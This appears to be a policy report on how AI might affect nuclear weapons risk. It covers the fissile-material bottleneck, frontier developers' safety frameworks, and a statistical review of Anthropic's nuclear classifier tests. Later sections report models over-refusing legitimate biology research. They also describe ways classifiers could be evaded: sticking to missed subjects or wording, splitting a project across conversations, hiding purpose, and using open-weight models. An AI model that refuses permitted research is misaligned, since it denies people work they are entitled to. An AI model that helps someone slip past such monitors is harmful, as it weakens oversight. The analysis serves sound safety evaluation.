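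For most of the world's fissile material, outsiders have only the owning governments' word that it is well guarded. International safeguards cover less than 1% of the highly enriched uranium and under a third of the plutonium, and they are designed to detect diversion by governments, not to prevent theft. Each state is responsible for protecting its material against theft. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that the IAEA has no legal authority over this protection, though the agency helps when a state asks.

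Some stocks may also become harder to protect. In May 2025 the United States ended a programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium and offered it to industry instead, according to IPFM. If companies accept the offer, more of the plutonium will probably travel between sites.

### What thefts and secret programmes show

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that the database listed 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved only grams, and the last to involve kilograms was in 1994.

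The known cases involving kilograms of material come from the years just after the Soviet Union collapsed. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* lists 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium from a Russian research organisation in May 1992, which Russian police recovered. In December 1994, police in Prague seized about 2.7 kg. According to Atomic Archive, the smugglers, who included a former Russian nuclear worker, had brought it in by train and hidden it for about six months while they looked for a buyer. Even if the Prague material had been pure uranium-235, it would have been about a tenth of a significant quantity.

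This record supports the argument, with some reservations. Czech police found the Prague uranium through an anonymous tip, not a border check. The IAEA (2019) counted 12 trafficking incidents with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium up to 2018, and said that some of the seized material appeared to be samples from larger unsecured stocks. States report to the database voluntarily, and nobody knows how many sales succeeded. Three decades without another kilogram seizure are good evidence that large thefts are rare, but the database would not include a theft that nobody noticed.

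States have found fissile material easier to get than terrorists have, but they have struggled to get it in secret. Allison and Herzog count four clandestine efforts that came to light after 1991: Iraq's uranium enrichment, Iran's undeclared enrichment and heavy water sites, a Syrian reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, and North Korea's restarted programme. The discovery of production facilities exposed the efforts in Iraq, Iran and Syria, as the argument predicts. But inspectors had largely missed Iraq's programme until 1991, and North Korea got the bomb even though other countries knew about its programme.

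Iran is a current test of the claim that outsiders can find large plants. In 2025 it told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. By November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

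The agency also can't establish how much highly enriched uranium Iran now has or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Its last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kg. In an earlier report, the IAEA (2026) warned that the longer it goes without checking Iran's declared material, the greater the risk that it can't give assurance that none has gone missing. Detection therefore depends on satellites, informants and, above all, access.

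### A simple model of a bottleneck

Suppose that anyone who sets out to make a bomb has to get the material, design the weapon and build it. Let m, d and b be the chances of succeeding at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of succeeding at all of them is

S = m × d × b

Perfect help with a step raises its chance of success to 1, which divides S by the step's old chance. Perfect design help therefore raises S by only 11% if d is already 0.9, but doubles it if d is 0.5. Raising m from 0.01 to 0.02 also doubles S, whatever d is.

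These invented numbers show how much depends on who is trying:

| Who is trying | m | d | b | S | S with perfect design help | S if m doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with excellent physicists | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Group with weaker physicists | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| State that already has the material | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45% | 90% | Cannot double |

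The chance of success, S, can never be higher than m, the chance of getting fissile material. For either group, S therefore stays below 1% however good its design and workshop are, and design help adds at most a quarter of a percentage point. This bottleneck makes design secrecy less valuable, but it doesn't reduce the value of refusing help with getting material. Perfect help of that kind would multiply S by 100 for both groups.

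The sides therefore disagree partly about the size of d. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that d can be high for very able physicists with three years to work, but most terrorist groups have no such people. A group of amateurs might start with a d of 0.05, and a model that raised it to 0.5 would multiply their chance of success by ten. That chance would still be small if m stayed at 0.01.

It is unrealistic to assume that the steps are independent. A state that can run an enrichment plant probably also has good engineers, so a high m tends to come with a high b. Help with one step can also affect another. A group that believes it has a working design may try harder to steal material, and may find it easier to recruit an insider or raise money. If so, design help raises m as well as d, and the model understates the effect of that help.

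The model also covers only a single attempt. If chatbots led twice as many groups to try, the expected number of successes would double even if no group's chances improved. A chatbot could encourage more attempts by making the project look easier than it is, and its answers might do this just as effectively when they are wrong.

### Could AI help with the material?

The most direct reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI might make fissile material easier to obtain. Allison and Herzog think language models could help engineer enrichment and reprocessing. Combined with 3D printing, the models might let a state make parts that export controls would stop it from buying. Allison and Herzog cite a 2025 book chapter by Kaplow and Musto, among other work, for the idea that models may soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design a weapon and conceal the effort.

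How much a chatbot would help probably varies with the task, and it might help a state more with purchasing than with engineering. Enrichment takes buildings, electricity and equipment that has to run reliably for months, and advice can't replace any of these. Secret procurement is mostly finding suppliers, corresponding with them and handling paperwork, which is much closer to what a language model does well.

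Theft is the other way to get fissile material. The Frontier Model Forum considered it together with the sabotage of nuclear facilities, and thought AI might accelerate existing threats rather than create new ones. The main concern is the civilian nuclear industry's openness with the public, which was safer when people had to request documents and read them one by one. Language models make that work less tedious, which may have removed some of the facilities' protection.

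Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and learning the necessary skills, and carrying it out. The experts they consulted expected AI to help most in the first two stages, when information matters most. At the facilities of greatest concern, attackers would probably still have to get inside in person. If they are right, AI could raise m somewhat, but guards and fences would limit the increase.

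Both publications nevertheless accept the bottleneck argument. The Frontier Model Forum calls access to high-quality material, rather than hazardous knowledge, the "principal bottleneck". It suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more appropriate than focusing on what AI models can do. The Forum's members make these models, and Anthropic planned to share its classifier through the Forum.

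The two publications should count as one piece of evidence, because they draw on the same series of discussions, which the Forum funded. AI companies also have an interest in a conclusion that leaves most of the work to nuclear operators. The conclusion could still be right, and the National Academies reached a similar view of the main barrier without the Forum's funding. The participants concentrated on theft and sabotage partly because they could discuss these without classified information about weapons, so their focus is not evidence that help with weapon design is unimportant.

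### A simulation of hiding and finding

AI could also help states to hide the plants that produce the material, or help other countries to find them. Allison and Herzog simulated this contest in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They convert their Relative Advantage Index (RAI), the ability to hide minus the ability to detect, into a chance of detection:

Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

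Detection is almost certain at the starting value of −30. The chance of detection is 55% when the two sides are level, and it never falls below 10%, however far ahead the hiders get, because any secret may leak.

Allison and Herzog assume that each of about ten technically advanced countries without nuclear weapons has a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme, which works out to one new programme every 20 years. The ability to hide a programme doubles every three years in their "Limited AI" scenario, every 25 months in "Disruptive AI" and every seven months in "Transformative AI". Detection improves slightly in the ordinary case and much more in a "moonshot", an early and expensive effort to build better detectors. In some runs, states also become up to four times as likely to start a programme once hiding one is clearly easier than detecting it.

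The simulation gives these chances of at least one undetected programme within ten years:

| Growth in the ability to hide | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detectors almost remove the risk if AI improves slowly, but barely reduce it if AI improves very fast. For the fast case, Allison and Herzog recommend export controls, limits on the release of model weights, and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

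Much of this follows from the inputs. The moonshot fails against fast AI because Allison and Herzog let the ability to hide grow to 120, while the best detectors reach only 82. The jump from 33% to 76% comes entirely from states trying more often. Without those extra attempts, the risk could not exceed about 36% however good AI became, because the simulation uses an average of half an attempt per decade and gives each attempt at least a 10% chance of being detected.

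The rate of attempts is uncertain too. Allison and Herzog check it against the secret programmes that other countries have discovered since 1991, but that count leaves out any programme nobody discovered, so the true rate could be higher.

The simulation is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. Allison and Herzog also accept part of the bottleneck argument. They cap the ability to hide in the simulation because they think limits on material and production would remain even with superintelligent help on design.

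### States that already have the material

For a state with enough fissile material, m is already 1, and the bottleneck is design and manufacture. Iran was close to this position before the airstrikes of June 2025. Keeping design knowledge from such a state could matter a great deal. In the table above, perfect design help raises the state's chances by 45 percentage points, compared with at most a quarter of a point for a terrorist group.

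This weakens the claim that knowledge doesn't matter, but it is a poor argument for a filter on a commercial chatbot. A state can assign its own physicists to the problem for years, so its d would probably become high eventually without any help. A model would mainly save it time, which could still matter if other countries were trying to stop the programme through negotiation or force. But the governments against which design secrecy is most useful are also among the users best able to avoid the classifier, because they could run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no American company would see the questions.

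### Radiological devices

A dirty bomb needs no fissile material, so the argument that fissile material is the barrier doesn't apply to it. The IAEA's database includes 730 thefts or attempted thefts of radioactive material since 1993, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Nearly 70% of the thefts in the past decade took place during authorised transport. Most of the lost and stolen items were radioactive sources used in industry, medicine or materials testing, and Physics Today reports that the items taken in more than half of the transport thefts have not been recovered.

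These numbers overstate the danger. Thieves often want a device for its resale or scrap value and may not care that it is radioactive. The IAEA ranks radioactive sources from Category 1, which can kill an unshielded person within minutes, to Category 5, the least dangerous. The authorities recover most of the missing sources in Categories 1 to 3, and those that stay missing are mainly in Categories 4 and 5.

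A dirty bomb takes much less technical knowledge than a nuclear weapon, so its d is probably high already and a chatbot can't raise it much. Locking up radioactive sources at hospitals and industrial sites, and guarding them on the road, would probably do more good than filtering conversations about them. Sabotage of a nuclear plant can also spread radiation without a bomb, but it requires detailed knowledge of a well-protected site, so an AI model might have more to add.

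### When a small change is still worth preventing

Defenders of the classifier can accept all of this and still argue that even small changes in the probability of a nuclear explosion matter because it would be so destructive. For the group with excellent physicists, perfect design help raises S from 0.45% to 0.5%. If a crude bomb in a city killed 100,000 people, that increase of 0.05 percentage points would mean 50 more expected deaths per attempt. A filter that flags conversations is a small burden by comparison, provided it works and the attempts are real.

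The reply shows that design help can be worth restricting, but not that restricting it is the best use of effort, because the size of the disaster increases the value of every other safeguard by the same factor. Doubling the same group's chance of getting material would add 450 expected deaths per attempt, nine times as many as the design help would. A government with more money or another weapons expert would still do better to use either to secure the material, unless the classifier gave much more protection for the same resources.

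Cost counts in the classifier's favour, because Anthropic pays for the software while governments pay for guards and inspectors, so it takes little money from physical security. The NNSA's experts are the main resource that the classifier and physical security both need.

### Why biology is different

Physical barriers are weaker for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum writes that nuclear security, unlike biosecurity, benefits from "inherent physical barriers and mature security frameworks". A small amount of a living organism can be grown into a large one, which is impossible with plutonium. Many ordinary laboratories work with dangerous organisms or have equipment that someone could misuse. Biology also has no counterpart to the enrichment plant, a huge, expensive facility that nearly every route to a nuclear weapon requires and that satellites can look for.

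In the product model, biology might have an m of 0.5, a d of 0.1 and a b of 0.5, which are also invented numbers. The chance of success is then 2.5%, and perfect help with the knowledge step raises it to 25%. The same chatbot could therefore be far more dangerous in one field than in the other. Anthropic's 2025 trial, in which Claude more than doubled the average score of participants' plans, is consistent with such a gap in knowledge. But a score for a written plan is not a probability of success, and a lack of tacit skill also limits makers of biological weapons.

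According to the Frontier Model Forum, harmful knowledge is also easier to single out in biology and chemistry than in the nuclear field, where it is hard to identify knowledge that is harmful by itself, apart from the threat to a particular facility. Governments have kept nuclear weapon designs secret since the 1940s, so a chatbot filter adds to existing protections. Biologists, by contrast, publish most of their work, and a filter may be one of the few barriers between a dangerous method and someone who wants to use it.

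A company with limited staff should therefore put more effort into restricting biological knowledge than nuclear knowledge. Within the nuclear field, restrictions help most when they make fissile material harder to get, so the company should give requests for help with secret enrichment, illegal purchases and theft priority over questions about how a warhead works. A filter for these requests would be harder to build well, because reactor engineers, exporters and safety inspectors have legitimate questions about the same plants and equipment.

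## How developers and lawmakers rank nuclear risk against biological risk

OpenAI and Anthropic have both ranked biological risk above nuclear risk in their safety frameworks, policies in which a developer names the dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have not followed OpenAI and Anthropic's ranking, and their rules still cover nuclear weapons.

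### OpenAI's research category

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped counting nuclear and radiological weapons among the risks it watches most closely. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits these "tracked categories" to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests major new models for these abilities and publishes the results. It won't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them without sufficient safeguards.

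OpenAI now treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a "research category". It promises to study how a model could contribute to harm from these weapons, work on ways to measure that ability, and share summaries where feasible. It sets no nuclear threshold that would delay a release.

A risk has to meet five criteria to be tracked:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path from an AI model to the harm.
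- **Measurable:** Tests can closely follow the ability that matters.
- **Severe:** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** The same people could not have done it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** The harm is immediate, or nobody can stop it once it has begun.

OpenAI doesn't specify which of these criteria nuclear risk fails to meet. The most likely one is measurability, because OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". Nuclear risk is very unlikely to have failed on severity.

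OpenAI writes that basic information about weapon design is public, but that much of what someone needs to make a working weapon is classified. It concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". It also mentions physical barriers, including access to fissile material and specialised equipment.

OpenAI gives both reasons in the same paragraph and doesn't say which mattered more. If the need for fissile material is what stops people, the risk from a chatbot is lower, whereas secrecy that prevents a proper test only makes the risk less well known.

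Neither applies well to radiological weapons such as dirty bombs, which OpenAI moved at the same time. OpenAI considers nuclear risks likely to be much more severe than radiological ones and prioritizes them in its research, so dirty bombs may not have met the severity criterion.

Despite the change, OpenAI still builds safeguards into its models against high-risk questions about making weapons and tests whether the models refuse them. If a model could significantly speed up someone's "development of or access to a nuclear threat" without detection, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. "Access" would cover help with getting fissile material.

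### From CBRN to CB at Anthropic

Anthropic used to have thresholds that covered nuclear weapons, at least on paper. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025 version) had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The lower one, CBRN-3, concerned help for people with a basic technical background. A model would reach the higher one, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that already had expert teams.

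That month Anthropic turned on its "ASL-3" protections, the set it required for CBRN-3, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that threshold. On its Frontier Red Team page, Anthropic describes the protections as covering certain CBRN tasks. But looking back in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) called the standard for deploying models "primarily about risks from chemical and biological weapons". Nuclear weapons seem to have had little influence on these protections even while the threshold included them.

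Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. The first keeps the wording about people with a basic technical background. A model reaches the second if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's.

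Anthropic calls these two levels CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) treated the underlying model as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but this was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

The old CBRN-4 threshold covered a state that has nuclear material but no weapon design, which may be the nuclear case where knowledge matters most. Nothing in the new policy clearly replaces it. A threshold for automated research mentions "weapons development" as a field where very fast progress could threaten international security, but Anthropic's evaluations for that threshold currently cover only AI research.

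Anthropic does not say why it removed nuclear weapons from its policy, either in the policy itself, its changelog or the announcement of version 3.0. The changelog calls that version a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement, which explains several other changes at length. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund noticed the omission and speculated that Anthropic may now think nuclear and radiological risks are unlikely to result in catastrophic harm.

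The silence is awkward because Anthropic had announced its nuclear classifier only six months earlier. Stelling and colleagues had already criticised developers for weakening commitments without clearly explaining why, because outsiders then can't tell whether a change is a sensible update or a lowering of standards.

### What Claude Fable 5 blocks

Anthropic's blocking classifiers follow the new priorities. Fable 5 is the version of the model for general use, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. According to the June card, Fable 5 has the classifiers against harmful chemical and biological use that Anthropic puts on all its recent frontier models. It also has new classifiers for four areas:

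- cybersecurity
- biology and chemistry
- distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model
- the development of frontier AI models

When one of the new classifiers is triggered in Anthropic's own apps, an older, weaker Claude model answers instead, and the user is told. For developers who connect their software to Fable 5 directly, the default is to block the request.

Nuclear weapons are not on the card's list, so these classifiers leave a nuclear question to Fable 5, which could still refuse to answer, while a user who asks about advanced biology may get the weaker model. The list covers only blocking, so Anthropic may still be running the nuclear classifier in the background.

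### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document to meet these rules, and both documents cover nuclear weapons.

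OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers all four CBRN categories, including help with designing, acquiring or using weapons and materials. But OpenAI defines the upper two of its three risk tiers entirely in biological and chemical terms. Tier 2 is help for novices with known biological or chemical threats, and Tier 3 is a novel threat comparable to the most dangerous biological agents. A model that gave excellent help with nuclear weapons would have no obvious place on this scale. OpenAI acknowledges that it builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and repeats its reasons from 2025 almost word for word.

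Anthropic published its document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before the California law took effect. In the announcement, Anthropic said the framework describes how the company assesses and mitigates nuclear and radiological threats as well as chemical and biological ones. The announcement does not give a nuclear threshold. In the June system card's summary of findings, the only weapons levels Anthropic applies under the framework are CB-1 and CB-2, the same as in its voluntary policy.

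Anthropic also wrote in that announcement that the law ensures developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it dropped nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy without comment. The law still worked as Anthropic had said it would, because nuclear weapons stayed in a document the company has to publish.

The law probably can't make a company test for nuclear risk in any particular way. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has written no nuclear threshold has nothing specific to violate. The European code is stricter. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk they identify.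 But a company that treats CBRN as a single risk could argue that biological thresholds are enough.

The documents also differ in how much harm a risk must involve to count. The last two columns below are rough judgements based on what the National Academies and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expect such weapons to do.

| Document | Harm that counts | Crude nuclear bomb in a city | Dirty bomb |
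|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes | Probably not |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident | Yes | Possibly, because of contaminated property |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | The most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Unclear | No |

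Radiological weapons therefore have a better claim to attention under the legal definition than under either company's own.

Other frameworks in place as of November 2025 included Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, Meta's Frontier AI Framework 1.1 and xAI's Risk Management Framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. Stelling and colleagues found that developers tend to focus on preset categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A CBRN heading is weak evidence that a company has a nuclear threshold, as OpenAI's tiers show.

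### Why nuclear risk ranks lower

OpenAI's documents directly support both the physical barriers and the difficulty of testing without secret information as explanations for its decision. The testing problem fits better. If OpenAI thought the lack of fissile material was enough to prevent the risk, it would have little reason to keep nuclear risk as a research subject or to plan consultations with the government.

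The testing problem is a natural reason to leave nuclear risk to the government. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires regular risk reports that set out the evidence about each threat and the company's reasoning. Anthropic has only the NNSA's summary results, so a nuclear chapter would contain very little evidence. That may be one reason Anthropic left it out, but this is an inference, as the company has not said so.

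Anthropic's documents give more support to limited resources as an explanation. The company wants its policy to focus on the risks "we prioritize most", and its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, covers only a few of them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, argues in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that such policies should aim for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain".

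Karnofsky also describes how much work it took to make the chemical and biological classifiers hard to bypass. Staff had to build them into Anthropic's production systems, keep them cheap to run, deal with false alarms, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get outside companies to use them when offering Claude. Karnofsky is unsure whether even that work was worthwhile. A blocking classifier for nuclear weapons would need much of the same work, for a risk that the company probably considers smaller.

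Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer sees nuclear risk as catastrophic enough, which is compatible with the policy's very high bar for catastrophe. But Karnofsky doesn't put chemical and biological weapons made by novices among the highest-stakes risks either, and Anthropic kept a threshold for those, so severity alone can't explain the choice. Anthropic may also have considered how likely AI is to be the deciding factor, in which case the physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon would matter again.

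A missing threshold is also poor evidence that a company thinks a risk is small. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its August 2026 risk report left them out of its main threats, an omission the blogger thezvi called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But Anthropic took cyberattacks seriously enough to build a blocking classifier for Fable 5.

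## What the classifier's test results show

Anthropic has published one set of results for the nuclear classifier, from the preliminary test it described in August 2025. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones, and Anthropic reported an overall accuracy of 96.2%. It did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but the percentages are enough for an estimate.

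### How many prompts of each kind

Since the classifier flagged no benign prompts, all its mistakes were concerning prompts that it missed. These were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all the prompts. If p is the concerning share of the test set, then

0.052 × p = 0.038, so p = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore concerning. FedScoop reported more than 300 prompts in total. If there were 300, about 219 were concerning and 81 were benign, and the classifier missed 11 of the concerning ones. The real total was probably slightly higher, because 312, with 12 misses, is the smallest number above 300 that matches both published percentages after rounding.

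The accuracy figure depends heavily on the mix of concerning and benign prompts in the test set. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have been 73% accurate on this set. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the same Anthropic classifier would have been 97.4% accurate.

The detection rate is more informative, and the test measured it fairly well. If the 219 prompts were a random sample of concerning conversations, its 95% confidence interval would be about 91% to 97%.

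The test measured false alarms much less precisely. Its zero false positives on 81 benign prompts are compatible with a classifier that wrongly flags as many as one benign conversation in 27. If a classifier wrongly flags a share f of benign conversations, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n of them is (1 − f)^n. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 81 prompts, 3/n is 3.7%, or one in 27.

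*BioFirewall* (2026) reports the same kind of result from a larger test of a filter for AI agents that plan genome-writing experiments. The filter refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which puts an upper limit of 1.03% on its rate of wrongful refusals. The paper adds that this limit applies to its own list of plans, not to real research in general. Anthropic's result likewise applies only to its own test prompts, which were not a random sample of real conversations.

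The score may also overstate the classifier's performance, because Anthropic revised the classifier between rounds of testing and, according to Axios, trained it on the synthetic prompts too.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, but the share among real users' prompts must be tiny. Suppose that users hold a million nuclear conversations, that 100 of them are concerning, and that the false positive rate is 1%. All three numbers are assumptions, though a 1% rate is well within the range consistent with the test results. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000 benign ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. At five minutes per flag, one person would need about 840 hours to review them all.

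The result changes a great deal with the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 49% |

Anthropic's test is compatible with every row of this table.

A second review can make a poor first filter usable. If, in the 1% case, it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the concerning conversations, about 100 false alarms and 90 concerning conversations remain. Nearly half of the remaining flags are then correct, and reading them takes about 16 hours. The second review also misses another five concerning conversations, which lowers the overall detection rate to 90%. If it clears only 90% of the false alarms, about 1,000 remain and only 8% of the flags are correct.

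Anthropic's second step cleared the false alarms about the Middle East, but the company has not published that step's error rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic system, which blocks help with CBRN weapons and gives some idea of what a second step can do. In a month-long trial on live traffic, a first check passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second check that used more computing power, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The second check therefore cleared about 99% of what reached it. However, many of those cases may have been easy to clear, and the figures don't show how many harmful ones it let through.

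A search of real conversations can also find very few genuine cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months. The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 search about 133 million exchanges for harmful biological content. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful were potentially dual-use. Contractors aren't typical users, so this is weak evidence of how often the public attempts such things. But it suggests that even a very selective filter may mostly flag innocent people and the company's own testers.

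The contractor case also shows that a detection rate applies only to the conversations a classifier checks. Anthropic ran the nuclear classifier on an undisclosed percentage of conversations. If that was 10%, the classifier would catch only about 9.5 of every 100 concerning conversations. Someone who held 20 such conversations would still have an 86% chance of being flagged at least once, if Anthropic picked conversations at random and the classifier's mistakes were independent.

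If the classifier missed 5% of concerning conversations at random, which is an optimistic assumption, a long weapons project would almost certainly trigger it eventually. But if the prompts it missed all came from one subject or shared one style of wording, a person who stuck to that subject or style might never trigger it. Anthropic did not say what the missed prompts had in common.

### What the synthetic prompts could not test

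The hardest real cases involve a user with a plausible reason to ask, such as an engineer who wants to know how an enrichment plant could fail. Anthropic's test was made of clear cases, so it can't show how often the classifier gets the harder ones right.

People may also hide their purpose, and research on biology requests suggests that this can matter a great deal. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and the software that runs them as agents. Many frontier models failed to recognise concealed threats, yet refused a significant share of routine research tasks. The paper's explanation is that refusals depend more on the wording of a request than on the biology behind it. A nuclear classifier built from a list of topics and technical details could have the same weakness, though the public description of the list is too vague to tell.

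Anthropic's published results cover single exchanges, so they also don't show whether the classifier would notice a weapons project split across several innocent-looking conversations.

The test also would not reveal subjects that the NNSA overlooked, even with more prompts of the same kind. Anthropic built the classifier from the agency's indicators and the test cases from its example prompts, so the classifier would probably miss those subjects too. Such gaps may be small because the agency knows the field better than anyone outside it, but an independent group of weapons specialists would be better placed to find them.

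Finally, the detection rate counts a flag as correct whether or not Claude's answer would have helped anyone. Suppose the classifier caught 95 conversations in which Claude refused or gave useless answers, and missed five in which it gave useful ones. It would still have a 95% detection rate, but nearly all the danger would be in the five it missed.

Red teamers unknowingly set off the live classifier, which is some evidence from outside the synthetic test. Without the number of attempts, though, the detection rate could be 99% or 30%.

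### How classifiers perform in chemistry and biology

Developers have published much more about filters for chemistry and biology, and the results suggest that false positives increase sharply as questions become more technical. Anthropic's earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% on much harder chemistry questions from GPQA, a set written by specialists. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives at the same level of protection, so the paper attributes the problem mainly to the classifiers' limited ability, which should improve with better models.

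Anthropic did not publish how difficult the benign prompts in its nuclear test were. If most were like ordinary questions about power stations or medical scans, zero false positives would be unsurprising. Reactor engineers and safeguards inspectors ask much more technical questions than these.

Cunningham and colleagues report a more recent refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic, well below the 0.38% for the 2025 system. Both figures are shares of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. If 1% of queries concerned chemistry, biology or nuclear technology, and all the refusals fell among them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing 5% of those queries. Cunningham and colleagues give no separate figure for nuclear queries.

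Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, compared how 19 models handled requests to help with protein design. They wrote 141 prompts in groups of three. Within a group the task stayed the same, but the protein came from a harmless human source, a dangerous pathogen, or a toxin or organism under the strictest controls. These are some of the results, with the last column showing how well each model separated the lowest-risk prompts from the highest-risk ones:

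| Model | Refused, lowest risk | Refused, highest risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 67.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 points |

Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every prompt in the highest-risk group, so Opus 4.7's stricter behaviour added refusals of legitimate work without catching anything more in that group. The numbers cover each company's whole service, including the model's own refusals, not just a classifier. Even the highest-risk prompts described legitimate research, so a refusal was not always the right answer.

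By the same measure, the nuclear classifier's difference would be 94.8 points, higher than for any model that Weidener and colleagues tested. The most likely explanation is that its test was easier. Weidener and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the target, so the models could tell prompts apart only by their risk. Anthropic's harmful and harmless prompts may have differed in many other ways that made them easy to tell apart.

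Catching more dangerous questions doesn't have to mean raising more false alarms. *BioTIER* (2026), a comparison of 52 models, found that models could refuse more dangerous biology questions without refusing more general biology questions. A poor result on legitimate questions is therefore partly due to design and effort, not just an unavoidable effect of safety measures.

Companies may still choose to accept many false alarms, especially at launch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, so it could offer the model for other subjects while refining the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the number of biology queries passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The announcement doesn't give the rate before or after, so users can't tell how many false alarms remain. Professional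 work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to the weaker model.

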